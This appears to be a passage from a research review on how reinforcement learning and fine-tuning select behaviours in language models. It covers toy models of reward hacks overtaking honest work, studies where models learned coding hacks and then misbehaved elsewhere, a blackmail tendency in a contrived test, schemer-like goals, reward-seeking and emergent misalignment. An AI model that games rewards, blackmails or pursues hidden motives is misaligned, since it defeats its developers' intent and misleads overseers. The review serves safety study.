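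When reinforcement learning works well, it may be because earlier training has left so many useful behaviours close by. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of Zyphra, estimated in the discussion with Patel that training on synthetic reasoning already takes a model 80% of the way to where reinforcement learning ends. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that specialists for different tasks are densely packed around a pretrained model's weights. Its method, RandOpt, makes random changes to the weights, checks which ones help, and combines the answers of the resulting models. Guessing small changes is feasible even for large language models, unlike guessing all the weights from scratch. The density of specialists is the nearest counterpart to local frequency, since it is measured around the current weights instead of across the whole space.

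Simplicity also seems to affect the order in which behaviours appear. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) follows a small agent learning to reach a piece of cheese. In about a third of the training episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability. Next it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. Each time its performance improved, its estimated local learning coefficient rose, as it did in the network that learned polygons. The frequency account predicts this order, but so does reachability, because a rule like "go up and left" earns rewards from the start.

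### Reward hacks and hidden motives

A reward hack earns a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a faulty program pass its tests. Geodesic models a system that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly, while a hack always works, so the average reward is 0.8 for honest attempts and 1 for hacks. If both are rare at first, the hack gains on the honest approach under the plain gradient only if its starting probability is more than 0.8 times that of the honest approach. A model that rarely hacks at first therefore learns to do the tasks honestly, but with further training it shifts to the hack because the reward is higher. Because sampling is random, a model that happens to try the hack a few times early on can also settle on it even if the average gradient would have led it to honest work first.

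MacDiarmid and co-workers at Anthropic studied real hacks in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Their models learned to hack during reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and then behaved badly in situations unrelated to coding. The researchers had first taught the models about possible hacks through synthetic documents or prompts, which corresponds to raising p in the softmax model. The results therefore show what can happen once hacks are common enough for training to find them, but they are a poor guide to how rare a hack could be and still spread. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute followed up this work in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and, as their title indicates, found some misalignment of this kind outside Anthropic's training environments.

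Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that removing examples of bad behaviour from fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly, so developers may not be able to keep p low this way before reinforcement learning begins. They studied traits that Google's Gemini model had acquired through fine-tuning on example answers, including confusion about dates and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. For both traits, they found small sets of prompts where dropping the examples did not remove the trait, but having a different model write the answers did. The starting frequency of a behaviour can thus come from data with no obvious sign of it.

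Rewards also fail to distinguish between motives that lead to the same actions. In another of Geodesic's models, one way of thinking is aligned and another is misaligned, and both do equally well in training. If their probabilities are p₁ and p₂, and their shared advantage over the average is a, the plain gradient gives

d ln(p₁/p₂)/dt = (p₁ − p₂) × a

When two behaviors are equally rewarded, the one that is more common at the start gets further ahead, so early frequency decides the outcome. This effect depends on the training method. Under the natural gradient, equal advantages leave the ratio of the behaviors' probabilities, p₁/p₂, unchanged apart from random sampling effects. Geodesic lists how the effect depends on such details as an open question, and stresses that toy models do not prove that language models behave this way. Based on the model, arguments that count possible goals may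 need to give less weight to the number of schemer-like goals than to how likely the system is to act on one when reinforcement learning begins.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

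A simple calculation with the natural gradient shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose that training divides its time equally among M kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind gets 1/M of the training, so it becomes common after a time of M × ln(1/p)/Δ. A general strategy benefits from all the training if what the model learns on one task carries over fully to the rest. Suppose both have an advantage Δ of 0.5, and the habit starts at a probability p of 0.01 and the general strategy at 0.00001. The habits then need about 9 × M units of time and the general strategy needs 23, so the general strategy becomes common first only if there are three or more kinds of task. Under the plain gradient, this would require more than a thousand kinds.

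*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, uses a more detailed model in which skills also improve with practice and carry over only partly between tasks. It leads to a similar conclusion, that a rarer tendency to seek reward can still win if training is varied enough. The number of tasks needed rises roughly as a power of the tendency's rarity. The result assumes that thinking about reward helps performance on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as specific skills do. One commenter objects that reward-seeking may add nothing to a model's specific skills, in which case no benefit would offset the extra learning it requires. If the prediction holds, starting frequency still matters, but how much depends on the choice of tasks.

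### Narrow data and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly in many unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Supervised fine-tuning supplies the harmful answers, so the model can learn them even if it would rarely produce them itself. This does not explain why the model learns more than the examples require. It could fit them either by giving bad advice only about medicine or by becoming generally malicious.

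Soligo, Turner and co-workers compared these two solutions in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). They could train a model to adopt the narrow solution by adding a penalty for changing its answers in other areas. But the general solution was more efficient, meaning it fitted the examples better for a weight change of the same size. It was also more stable, in that randomly disturbing the weights worsened its fit less.

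Stability in this sense is robustness, but training reaches the general solution without the drift that Wagner's mechanism requires. The result is therefore closer to survival of the flattest than to the robustness account. It also fits the frequency account, because stable solutions usually have more volume.

Efficiency is just as ambiguous. Gradient training can quickly reach a solution that fits well after a small change to the weights. But random sampling would also favour such a solution if the samples came from a normal distribution centred on the starting weights, since small changes would then be more likely than large ones. The two measurements explain why the general solution is easy to learn, but they don't support one account over the other. To tell the accounts apart, researchers could make many random changes to the weights, keep the ones that fit the harmful examples, and see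 whether most of the resulting models are broadly misaligned. If not, the preference for the general solution must come from the gradients that training follows.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to see whether training would settle on a different solution. They found no run that stayed better aligned in general while fitting the narrow data equally well. This suggests that the outcome does not depend much on the path, though other changes to training might have had more effect. They also found that they could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning, in response to the test questions alone, to predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. The starting weights thus already contain much of what determines the outcome, as one would expect from both local frequency and reachability.

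The phenomenon may be less uniform than these explanations assume. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, but notes that the explanation is contested and that scores can shift substantially with the judge and the threshold. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it quite brittle. A few good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely an effect of answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.
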